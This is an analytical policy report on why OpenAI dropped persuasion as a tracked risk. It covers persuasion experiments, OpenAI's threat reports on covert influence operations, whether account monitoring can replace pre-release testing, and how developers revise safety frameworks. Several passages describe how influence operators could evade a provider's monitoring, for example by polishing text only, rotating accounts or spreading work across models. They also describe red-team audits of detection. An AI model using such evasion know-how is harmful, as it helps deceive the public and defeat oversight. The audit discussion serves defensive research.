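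Trust is also partly a property of a community. If half of a town's residents start to suspect that any message might be fake, the other half will find it harder to organise a petition or raise money, even if their own opinions haven't changed. An experiment that compares individuals within the town will miss this effect, because the effect reaches both the treatment and control groups.

One way around these problems is a staggered rollout, in which a company releases a product in some regions before others, preferably chosen at random, and researchers compare the two groups in the meantime. This lets them measure effects on whole communities, but it gives them much less information than the number of users suggests. Suppose that 20 regions get a new chatbot first and 20 get it later, and that shifts in support for a party normally vary between regions with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage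 points. The 95% interval for the chatbot's effect would be about 1 point either way, even if every region had a million residents. That is ten times the change that produced 10,000 votes in the earlier example. A staggered rollout could detect a large effect on trust, but probably not a small effect on an election. The comparison also ends when the last region gets the product, so it can't measure harms that take longer to develop.

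Panel surveys ask the same people the same questions over several years. They can detect slow changes and show whether someone's attitudes changed before or after they began to use a chatbot heavily. But lonely or distrustful people may choose to use chatbots more. Measurement error is another problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, explains that random mistakes in classifying patients usually make a real effect look smaller. The same would happen if people misremembered how often they used a chatbot.

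Access to company data could reduce that error, since a developer has records of how much people use its products and what its models tell them. With users' consent, independent researchers could link those records to survey answers or, where the law allows, to whether someone voted. Privacy and the company's control over what it shares are obstacles, and data from one developer wouldn't show what the same people read elsewhere. None of these methods would settle whether chatbots had damaged public trust, but together they could show whether large changes were happening.

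### When a harm is too small to detect

People who want a shorter list can fairly reply that if a large, careful study finds nothing, the harm may be trivial. With 10,000 people per group, the hypothetical persuasion experiment could exclude any average shift much bigger than a point, and a smaller shift may well not matter for most opinions. Nobody would keep a drug off the market because a trial couldn't prove that it never caused a headache. The same guide to drug safety warns that excessive caution and demands for more data can reduce the overall health benefits of research.

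The reply is strongest when the harm to each person is small and doesn't add up to a larger one. It is weaker for votes, where a tiny average effect can change who wins an election. An average can also hide harm to a vulnerable minority, which was Radsch's concern. If 1 person in 100 moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move, the average would shift by only half a point.

No study can rule out every imaginable harm. For example, nobody can prove that chatbots won't slowly make people less patient or less interested in marriage. If being impossible to rule out were enough to put a risk on a developer's list, the list would never end. Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

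A risk isn't worth tracking just because nobody can measure it. There also has to be some reason for concern, and for persuasion the experiments provide one. The uncertainty is about how shifts of a few points add up across millions of people over several years. A developer that thinks the total effect is trivial could publish its estimates, with ranges, of how many people a campaign would reach, how much each person's views would change and how long the change would last. Others could then check which estimate the developer's conclusion depends on.

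## Whether usage rules and monitoring can replace testing before release

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it said it would rely on usage rules for its products and on investigators who look for violations. If that works well, the weaknesses of persuasion tests matter much less, because OpenAI could stop harmful campaigns without knowing exactly how persuasive its models are.

### The case for watching accounts

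A persuasion test measures how people respond to a model's words in a controlled setting. The harm from a real campaign depends on who sends which message to whom, and a developer can't observe that until people use the model.

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes how someone linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Six of them appeared on X, each from a different account. The most popular got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. No test of the model's writing could have predicted that gap. Views don't show that anyone changed their mind, but a tweet with only 57 views can't do much harm, even if it is well written.

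The same request can also be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it. An essay on tariffs could be a student's homework or part of a covert operation. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that much of the activity it investigates falls into a grey area, such as translating text or building a website. It therefore looks for patterns in how an account behaves instead of judging single exchanges.

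Investigators can also find evidence that has nothing to do with the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of social media posts led to a fake think tank that claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. A provider that finds such an operation can ban the accounts and warn social media companies without waiting for the next model. In May 2026, OpenAI still argued that system-level measures are the best response to manipulation.

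### What OpenAI put in place of tracking

OpenAI sets rules for its models in the Model Spec and also has rules for its customers. Its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, as OpenAI describes it, would cover an honest campaign leaflet as well as a deceptive one. Separate rules prohibit fraud and scams.

The models refuse some requests that break these rules. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user connected to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and negative comments on social media. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another case, in which ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. But it wrote comments for the same group of accounts about data centres raising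 electricity bills, a complaint that many Americans make sincerely. A model can refuse a plainly harmful request, but it has little basis for refusing when the only problem is who will post the answer.

OpenAI can change these rules more easily than its framework, because the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework but not to the rules. According to the broadcaster CNA, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One is human agency, meaning that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. This value is closer than a ban on political manipulation to the concern behind the old persuasion category, because it also applies when no user is trying to manipulate anyone. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

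The threat reports, which OpenAI has published since February 2024, are the other part of the replacement. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds, including those run by hackers and scammers. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* puts the number of influence operations at 30 by October 2026.

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. An operation in Category 1 stays on one platform and nobody else picks it up. Category 2 means activity on several platforms with little real engagement, Category 3 means some spread among real communities, and Category 4 means mainstream media have carried the material. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a typical Category 2 case. A marketing company in the Philippines posted thousands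 of comments on TikTok and Facebook, mostly praising President Marcos. None of the comments OpenAI found got more than nine replies, likes or shares, and most got none.

OpenAI gave a Russian operation a Category 5 rating in October 2026, the highest so far, as reported in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

| OpenAI's report | Influence operations | Reach, on OpenAI's ratings |
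|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 6 | Includes three in Category 2 and one at the low end of 3, if its engagement was genuine |
| October 2025 | 2 | Both in Category 2 |
| February 2026 | 4 | Two at the low end of Category 4, one at the top of 3, one unrated |
| June 2026 | 2 | Category 1 |
| August 2026 | 1 | Low end of Category 3 |
| October 2026 | 2 | One in Category 5; the other in 4 for its articles and 2 for its social media posts |

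All four operations that reached Category 4 or higher got material into real news outlets. One placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist. The photograph used for him also appears on the profile of a law student from St Petersburg. The Iranian operation in the October 2026 report got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets under seven fake bylines.

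KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains why the Russian operation was rated Category 5. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. A persuasion test would not have been informative about this campaign, because its success depended on deceiving a few schools.

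These cases support OpenAI's view that distribution matters more than the quality of the writing, at least for such covert operations. But the operations mostly produced posts, comments and articles, while the large effects on opinion in the experiments came from conversations. The closest case to this in the threat reports is a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men on to staff on Telegram, who used ChatGPT to write messages pressing them for ever larger payments. OpenAI banned the scammers, but only after people had lost money. It thought they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, based on the scammers' own messages, which it couldn't verify.

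### What the count of bans leaves out

It is hard to estimate the total number of operations from the number detected without knowing the detection rate. If OpenAI has caught 30 influence operations, the total that have used its models is about 33 at a 90% detection rate and about 300 at a 10% rate. Its published reports would look much the same in either case.

The operations OpenAI catches may also be unusually careless. Several pasted internal reports or performance reviews into ChatGPT, and a worker in one scam centre gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian operators' attempt to save effort with AI had helped get them caught. A more disciplined operation might use ChatGPT only to polish paragraphs, and would be much harder to spot. Investigations of two other operations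 began with tips from Meta, so OpenAI's own monitoring may have missed them.

OpenAI may also take a long time to catch an operation. The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, which suggests that the operation ran for more than a year. Delay matters most before an election. The June 2025 report covers about three months of work and includes a Russian operation that wrote about Germany's February election, so OpenAI probably banned those accounts after the vote. The operation's Telegram channel had only 1,755 subscribers, so the delay may have done little harm, but it would have done more if the campaign had been effective.

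The estimates of reach are uncertain too. OpenAI first put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, partly because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to add their own content, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2. Fake likes can inflate an estimate, as OpenAI suspected in another case. An estimate would be too low if an operation also influenced people through private messages, which outsiders can't see.

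Banning an operation from ChatGPT doesn't necessarily end it. Stop News came back after OpenAI first exposed it in 2024, and the Philippine marketing company tried several times to return. Another banned group later used Anthropic's models. The campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, although the posts OpenAI could find had hardly any audience. Banned operators probably lose time and money, but OpenAI would need to follow them after the ban to know how much.

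### What usage rules do not cover

Usage rules apply only to people who use the provider's service. In August 2025, four months after it dropped persuasion as a risk category, OpenAI released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI can't see what people do with those copies or ban anyone from using them, and a user with some technical skill can train a copy to stop refusing requests.

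OpenAI's framework treats releasing a model's weights as a new deployment that may need testing, and says testers should match their effort to the access an attacker would have, for example by training the model further. This rule covers only the risks OpenAI still tracks, which no longer include persuasion. An open-weight model can therefore be released without a persuasion test, and afterwards OpenAI has no accounts to monitor. This is the clearest gap in replacing testing with usage rules and monitoring, because a developer also can't take back published weights.

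Covert operators can already choose from other open-weight models. The Chinese user who asked about Takaichi described teams in one province experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models they could run locally. OpenAI couldn't confirm the claim, and the operators in the June 2026 report used ChatGPT even though they were also Chinese. Neither monitoring nor testing at OpenAI can stop someone from using DeepSeek, but testing an OpenAI model before publishing its weights would at least show how much it adds to what operators can already do.

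Rules against misuse also don't cover influence that comes from the model's ordinary behaviour. In *Hidden Persuaders*, voters moved towards Biden after talking to models that nobody had told to argue for him. Nobody in that situation breaks a usage rule, and an investigator looking for suspicious accounts would find only ordinary people asking about politics. The Model Spec addresses such influence, at least in principle, and OpenAI says it also studies bias and the effects of its products on emotional well-being. But OpenAI can find out whether a model follows the Model Spec only by testing it, so the Model Spec can't replace testing for this part of the risk.

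### Why biology and cybersecurity keep both

For the risks it tracks, OpenAI tests a model's ability first and treats monitoring as an addition to testing, not a replacement. If the model reaches the High threshold, the safeguards OpenAI may use are monitoring, making the model refuse reliably, and limiting who has access to it.

OpenAI also requires human and automated monitors to stop malicious users within an acceptable time and before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. It says it will find a way to measure how well each safeguard works and set a level the safeguard must reach. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, and OpenAI may bring in outsiders to try to defeat the safeguards. When OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, it kept the monitoring but did not carry over these requirements.

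Developers have good reasons to treat persuasion less strictly than biology. In biology, one user the monitors miss could start an epidemic, so catching nine out of ten dangerous users isn't nearly enough. Missing one in ten covert influence campaigns would usually do little damage, judging by the campaigns OpenAI has caught. Persuasion is also a normal part of teaching, advertising and politics, so a developer can't just train a model to refuse it. OpenAI could reasonably release a very persuasive model with monitoring alone, but it would be reckless to do the same with a model that could help a novice make a pathogen.

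Cybersecurity is a closer comparison and less favourable to OpenAI's decision. Hackers, like propagandists, often make requests that look innocent, and much of the harm depends on whom they target. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had found no evidence that its models had given the hackers it caught any new offensive ability. It kept testing, and eleven months later it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. From its threat reports alone, OpenAI would have known what criminals had done with earlier models, but not what the next model could do.

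Persuasion might never make the same jump, but threat reports can't show whether it has. Persuasion is too similar to cybersecurity to justify dropping the measurements, even though it differs enough from biology to justify weaker safeguards and perhaps never delaying a release. The tests could also help investigators. If they showed that a new model was much better than the last one at getting people to donate money, investigators would know to look harder at accounts that write appeals for cash.

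### How to tell whether monitoring works

The most direct check on OpenAI's monitoring would be for an outside team to run fake influence operations through ordinary ChatGPT accounts without telling the investigators when or how many. If OpenAI caught 45 of 60, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63 to 84%. If it caught all 60, the miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. The team could also record how long each campaign ran before OpenAI found it and how much text the campaign had produced by then.

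The results would depend on how the fake operators behaved. If the team copied the operations in the threat reports, it would measure how well OpenAI catches the kinds of operations it already knows how to catch. Some of the planted campaigns should therefore be more careful, perhaps spreading their work over several companies' models or using a new account for every conversation. A Russian-speaking malware developer tried using new accounts this way in 2025, and OpenAI still caught him. The team also couldn't publish its propaganda without deceiving real people. Investigators often match ChatGPT's output to posts they find online, so a test without any posts might underestimate how well OpenAI catches real campaigns.

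Another method uses real operations and is based on how biologists count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, return them, and see how many of a second catch have marks. Here, a social media company would compile its own list of influence operations that used ChatGPT, without tips from OpenAI, and the two companies would compare lists. Suppose OpenAI lists 30 operations, Meta lists 12, and 4 appear on both lists. OpenAI has then found a third of the operations on Meta's list. If it has found the same share of all operations, there are about 90 in total.

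This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. But large and clumsy operations are easier for both companies to find, so the lists would overlap too much and the true total would probably be higher than 90. Meta also can't easily tell which model wrote a post, so OpenAI would have to search its records for the text. Even so, a rough estimate would be much more useful than a count of bans. OpenAI has already published a somewhat similar estimate, that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. It could explain how it made that estimate and try something similar for influence operations.

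Outside auditors could check what neither method covers. They could examine a random sample of accounts that produce a lot of political text, including accounts OpenAI's systems never flagged, and count the covert campaigns among them. They could also review cases investigators closed without a ban, and bans that hit legitimate users, since a provider can raise its detection rate by banning too many people. Auditors would need access to private conversations, so OpenAI would have to remove names and limit what information the auditors could take away.

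If carefully run test campaigns planted on its service rarely lasted more than a few weeks, OpenAI would have a strong argument that it can manage covert campaigns there without a persuasion threshold. That result would not show that it can manage the risk from models whose weights it has published, or from a chatbot that favours one side without being asked.

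## Political and commercial reasons for shortening a risk list

An organisation can take a risk off its list without claiming that the risk is small or that monitoring will deal with it. Two governments openly set subjects aside for policy reasons in 2025. AI companies face commercial pressure to do the same, but they don't give that as their reason, so their motives are much harder to establish.

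### Misinformation in the American guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) explains how to map, measure and manage the risks of AI systems, including risks to society. Unlike a developer's framework, it can't delay a release. In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

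The White House's reason was free speech. It wanted developers to build AI with free expression in mind and didn't want government policy to get in the way. In January 2025, President Trump had signed an order accusing the previous administration of censoring people under the guise of fighting misinformation. The White House didn't argue in the plan that AI-generated falsehoods were rare or harmless. Its position doesn't depend on that, since someone can believe misinformation does great damage and still not want a federal agency advising companies about it.

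The administration kept an interest in some related risks. In the same plan, it asked NIST to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide presentation from March, lists "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives" among the results. The White House also asked NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline. The administration evidently thinks AI can spread political messages and convincing fakes. It wants NIST to measure some of this but to stay out of misinformation as a general subject.

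NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. In the March presentation it still listed the revised framework as future work. In April it released a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure, and on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page it still described version 1.0 as "being revised". On 30 September 2026, fourteen months after the plan, it updated its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page without mentioning a new version. It had already replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI" almost everywhere on that page, to comply with a presidential order issued the day before.

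Changing a term is quick, but NIST wrote the 2023 framework after a public request for information, several drafts and multiple workshops, and it may be repeating some of those steps. In its notices, NIST gives no reason for the delay.

### Bias and free speech at the UK institute

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would explore harms ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the change as a way to protect citizens from people who would use AI against British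 institutions, and as part of the government's plan for economic growth.

This is mostly an argument about priorities, much like the argument for a short list of tracked categories. The government didn't claim that biased systems had become less common or less harmful. It also kept some work related to persuasion. The crimes it named included fraud, which OpenAI's old persuasion category partly covered, and the institute's researchers later took part in the large persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026.

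Both governments were entitled to make these choices. Britain already has an equality regulator, so a minister can reasonably leave bias to other bodies, and an administration can reasonably decide that a standards agency shouldn't advise on disputed speech. Critics of either decision have to argue about what government should do, and a study showing that chatbots spread falsehoods would be relevant to that argument but wouldn't settle it.

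For the same reason, neither decision is evidence that a risk is low. A company that stopped testing for misinformation because NIST had dropped the word would be mistaking a judgement about a federal agency's role for a finding about the company's own product.

### Speed and the cost of testing

AI companies are under pressure to release models quickly. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that more frequent releases require evaluations that "scale", by which it mostly means automated tests, with occasional slower studies to check them. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test about viruses or check whether a model has broken into a server. The most informative persuasion tests need people, so they are poorly suited to this approach.

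Paying participants is probably a minor obstacle. At £10 each, the 610 people in Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro study would have cost about £6,000, and the 10,101 in its larger study about £100,000, which are small sums for a company that trains frontier models. Time is a bigger problem, because researchers have to design the study, get ethical approval, recruit people and analyse the results, perhaps while the model is still changing. But OpenAI also had cheap automated tests, such as the game in which one model tries to get money out of another. It could have kept running those at every release and saved the human studies for large jumps in capability.

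Safety work generally seems to have been struggling to keep up with releases. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week as the new framework, and that OpenAI said the model wasn't a frontier model. Miranda Bogen told them that companies were launching models well before the documentation they had promised, or without it.

Decisions about the list also rest with people who have to think about revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decisions under the framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, although the board can reverse them. This arrangement is normal for a company, but it means that commercial pressure could shape the list without anyone recording it as a reason.

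### Clauses about rivals

Competition has a more visible effect on safeguards. OpenAI's section on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what already exists, covers the case where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in a tracked category without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

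Goldman and Kahn summarised the clause as letting OpenAI consider releasing a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is somewhat stricter, because OpenAI would still need better safeguards than the rival. But the rival's safeguards could be very weak, so this condition doesn't set much of a minimum. OpenAI also tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, without repeating the three conditions.

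Google DeepMind included a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise these documents, reports that the previous version had no such provision. When DeepMind decides whether its safeguards against misuse, including harmful manipulation, are adequate, it may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same threshold with less effective protection. If one has, DeepMind reasons, its own release is less likely to add much risk. DeepMind doesn't promise to tell the public when it relies on this reasoning, or to stay more protective than the rival. It argues that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

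In February 2026, Anthropic took rivals into account differently in version 3.0 of its policy. In a passage Zhu quotes, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise applies only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

There is a decent argument for such clauses. If anyone can get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by withholding its own. But each company can cite the other to justify weakening its safeguards, and the risk grows each time one does. A second model gives attackers another option if the first company fixes its safeguards, and a third makes it even harder to restore effective safeguards.

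None of these clauses lets a company stop testing. OpenAI doesn't consider rivals' models when deciding what to track, since its "net new" criterion compares a model with a world that has no frontier AI. A company worried about competition could therefore keep a category and measure it while relaxing the safeguards, so competition alone doesn't require removing the category.

### How openly developers revise their frameworks

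Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, a total of 43 files, including those that developers replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had published more than one numbered or dated version. For 12 of their 19 revisions, Zhu traced each commitment, meaning any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly.

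For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the new one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change counted as material only if it altered the commitment's substance, such as who must act, what triggers the duty or how binding it is. Zhu then checked what the developer's own account of the revision, such as a change log or an announcement, disclosed about each change. A change was "announced" if the account identified it and its direction, and "partly announced" if the account mentioned the commitment or its general area but didn't say what had happened to it. Otherwise it was "silent".

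The table covers the eight traced revisions that came with an account. Some of the figures are calculated from Zhu's totals.

| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 57 | 69 | 61 | 187 |
| Strengthened | 26 | 12 | 16 | 54 |
| Newly added | 57 | 53 | 41 | 151 |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. The revisions weakened, removed or moved 43 more commitments.

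Developers clearly announced 48% of the changes that strengthened a commitment and 30% of those that weakened one. They said nothing about a similar share of each, 30% of the strengthening changes and 33% of the weakening ones. Most of the gap in clear announcements arose because developers that weakened a commitment were more likely to mention the general subject without saying that the commitment had become weaker.

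Zhu considers two explanations for why weakenings are less visible in change logs. The people who write the logs may record the changes they set out to make and overlook the rest, or an organisation may describe what it adds more readily than what it loosens. Zhu thinks the second fits better, because the first does not explain why weakenings in particular would be less visible, but draws no conclusion about intent. The study does not measure whether developers gave good reasons for their changes. A change can count as announced even if it is explained poorly or not at all.

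The coding is seriously limited because Zhu was the only human coder. Claude did most of the first round, and further runs and other versions of Claude checked it, although its developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of material changes that were silent fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified changes as "partly announced". The share that developers had not clearly announced fell only from 67% to 64%, so that figure is much more reliable.

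Zhu doesn't count removed risk categories separately, so the study can't show how often developers drop one. The nearest figures are for individual commitments. In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, developers removed 31 commitments outright but clearly announced only 8 of those removals. They clearly announced a little over half of the 28 changes to the scope of testing, which include changes to the risks they test for.

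By Zhu's definitions, the removal of persuasion would count as announced, since OpenAI named it in the change log and said how it would handle the risk instead. Other changes in the same revision were less visible. The twelve-item change log omitted a new footnote in which OpenAI wrote that models fine-tuned from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. In April 2025, Steven Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" in its treatment of fine-tuned models, and Zhu's coding supports him on that point.

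Until version 3.0, Anthropic promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but that it didn't yet understand well enough to set thresholds for. The list was a little like OpenAI's research categories. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, and Zhu found no mention of the change in the long announcement.

### What is known about motive in the persuasion case

OpenAI was more open about dropping persuasion from its risk list than developers usually are about weakening a commitment. There is no direct public evidence, such as an internal memo or an account from someone involved, that the company did so for commercial or political reasons.

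Some critics suspected that OpenAI had commercial reasons for shortening its risk list. Oren Etzioni wondered whether revenue was a motive, and Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, drives OpenAI's decisions. Marcus also pointed to the company's proposed social media platform, which he saw as a shift towards selling private data. Neither offered evidence about how OpenAI had made this decision.

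The circumstantial case that OpenAI dropped persuasion for commercial reasons is reasonable but incomplete. Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI would not release a model with more than Medium risk. Persuasion had been at Medium since 2024, and scores on some of the tests were rising, so dropping the category removed one possible obstacle to a future release. But the same revision allowed OpenAI to release a High model with sufficient safeguards, so it no longer had to drop a category to avoid an outright ban. OpenAI also kept its rule against political campaigning and lobbying, which rules out an obvious market for persuasive AI. Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI for much the same customers, added manipulation to its framework five months later.

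A political motive is harder to support. OpenAI removed the category three months before the Action Plan, though the January order had already made clear how the administration viewed misinformation work. OpenAI kept publishing reports on covert influence operations, including Russian ones, and was supporting state laws on tracing the origin of AI content. A company trying to avoid the subject would probably have done less of both.

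The people who made the decision may have believed the reasons they gave and also been glad to have one less risk to test for.

### Telling the grounds apart

Outsiders can often observe how a decision was made, even though they can rarely observe the motive. The table covers the two government decisions and OpenAI's decisions on persuasion and on nuclear and radiological risk. For each one, it shows whether the evidence came before the decision, whether every category got the same test, whether outsiders reviewed the decision, and whether anything could reverse it.

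| Decision | Evidence beforehand | Same test for every category | Outside review | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, persuasion | Published Medium ratings, which OpenAI didn't cite as its reason | Published criteria, but no account of which one persuasion failed | Consultation on the framework in general, none reported on persuasion | A review of the framework at least once a year, with no named trigger |
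| OpenAI, nuclear and radiological | A low result from unclassified testing | The same criteria, with specific obstacles explained | Planned consultation with US officials | Periodic review as a research category |
| White House, misinformation | None offered | No, it named three subjects to take out | None reported before the instruction | A new instruction |
| UK government, bias and free speech | None offered | A general preference for security risks, with no published comparison | None reported | A new decision by ministers |

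The two government decisions have little evidence behind them, which is consistent with the governments presenting them as policy and never claiming to have measured anything. The usual checks on such decisions are elections, legislatures and public consultation. NIST could consult the public by inviting comments on a draft of the revised framework, as it did before 2023.

OpenAI's decision on nuclear risk looks most like one made on the merits. An expert could dispute the reasons, and there is a process by which that might change something. Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained its narrower weapons thresholds, so they can't be assessed in the same way.

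OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion falls in between. Its published criteria count in its favour, because a company looking for a pretext would do better with none. But OpenAI accepted an indirect route to severe harm as enough for AI self-improvement and didn't explain why persuasion's indirect routes weren't enough. It also decided just before the Yale experiments and the study of 19 models provided much better evidence. OpenAI may not have known about either, but it gave no sign of wanting such results before it decided.

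These questions can't show that a decision was wrong, since a company could drop a category to save time and happen to be right about the risk. The reasons still matter, because someone who removed a risk based on the evidence should be willing to reconsider when the evidence changes, while a policy decision may stand until the government changes. In April 2025 OpenAI didn't say which findings about persuasion would make it reconsider, so nobody could judge later experiments against a standard it had set.

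## How much evidence a removal should require

A developer reviewing its risk list can mistakenly drop a real risk or keep tracking one that isn't real. Unnecessary tracking wastes money and testers' time every year, and the developer knows roughly how much. Dropping a real risk may cause no harm for years and then cause a great deal, mostly to people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own losses would drop categories too readily, so the comparison has to include everyone's losses.

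### Comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the chance that a harm happens in a given year if the developer doesn't track the risk. Let L be the loss if the harm happens, and s the share of that loss that tracking would avert, for example by leading to better safeguards or a delayed release. Tracking then saves an average of p × L × s per year. If C is the yearly cost of tracking, the developer should keep tracking while p × L × s is more than C.

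Nobody knows p exactly. A cautious developer would use the upper bound, the highest value that its evidence doesn't rule out, and would stop tracking only when

(upper bound on p) × L × s < C.

The break-even probability is therefore C / (L × s). Suppose tracking costs $2 million a year, the harm would cost $1 billion, and tracking would avert 10% of it. Tracking saves $100 million if the harm happens, so it pays for itself if the chance of harm is above 2% a year. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 150 clean, independent observations to bring the 95% upper bound down to 2%. The other rows in the table change one number at a time.

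| Yearly cost of tracking | Loss if the harm happens | Share averted | Break-even chance per year | Clean observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1 billion | 10% | 2% | About 150 |
| $2 million | $1 billion | 1% | 20% | About 14 |
| $10 million | $1 billion | 10% | 10% | About 29 |
| $2 million | $20 billion | 10% | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| $2 million | $200 billion | 10% | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

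The $10 million row fits a company whose testers are scarce. If the people who run persuasion tests would otherwise prevent $10 million a year in expected losses from biological weapons, the persuasion tests cost at least that much a year, even if the payroll is smaller. This calculation puts a number on the argument for a short list, and it can change the answer.

The reason to use the upper bound instead of the best estimate is that the developer runs the tests, gains from a low result and doesn't bear most of the loss. One objection is that the upper bound makes every risk look worse than the best estimate does, so some empty categories stay on the list longer than they should. A formula that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance as 1/(n + 2) after n clean observations, if every value seemed equally likely beforehand. By that estimate, 48 clean observations would be enough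 in the first example.

A bigger difficulty is what counts as an observation. Since p is a yearly chance, a clean observation is a year in which people widely used a capable model, nobody tracked the risk, and somebody would have noticed the harm if it had happened. Two clean years give an upper bound of about 78%. Counting a dozen developers' models separately would give 24 observations over two years and a bound of about 12%, which is still six times the break-even chance in the first example. The models shouldn't count separately, because they resemble one another and the same scammers can use any of them.

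Testers can try to collect observations faster by simulating attacks, but they then have to make the generous assumption that each simulated attack counts as a whole year of real ones. So a clean record will rarely justify a removal unless the possible loss is fairly small, and it could almost never justify one for a harm as large as OpenAI's severity threshold. In that case, the developer would have to argue instead that the loss couldn't be that large, that tracking would prevent hardly any of it, or that the model lacks some ability the harm depends on.

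### Why the bound expires

The rule of three assumes that the chance of harm stays the same from one observation to the next. With AI it probably doesn't, since the next model may be more capable and more people may use it.

Suppose a developer has 600 clean observations, which put the upper bound at 0.5%, a quarter of the 2% break-even chance in the first example. If better models double the true chance every year, the bound reaches 2% after two years, or after one year if they double it every six months. A developer that stopped at 150 observations would start with a bound of 2% and no margin, so its result could be out of date by the next release.

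Nobody knows how fast persuasion risk grows or whether it grows smoothly. It might level off, and an old result would then stay valid for longer. A developer can still pick a cautious doubling time, work out how many doublings its margin allows, and set a date after which it will no longer rely on the result.

### When nobody can price the loss

The rule needs a figure for the loss, and a swung election doesn't have one. We can instead calculate how large the loss would have to be for tracking to be worthwhile. If the upper bound on p is 1%, and tracking averts 10% of the loss and costs $2 million, then tracking is worthwhile if a swung election costs society more than $2 billion. People who would never agree on an exact figure might well agree that it is above $2 billion. They can then discuss the probability and the share averted, which evidence can help them estimate.

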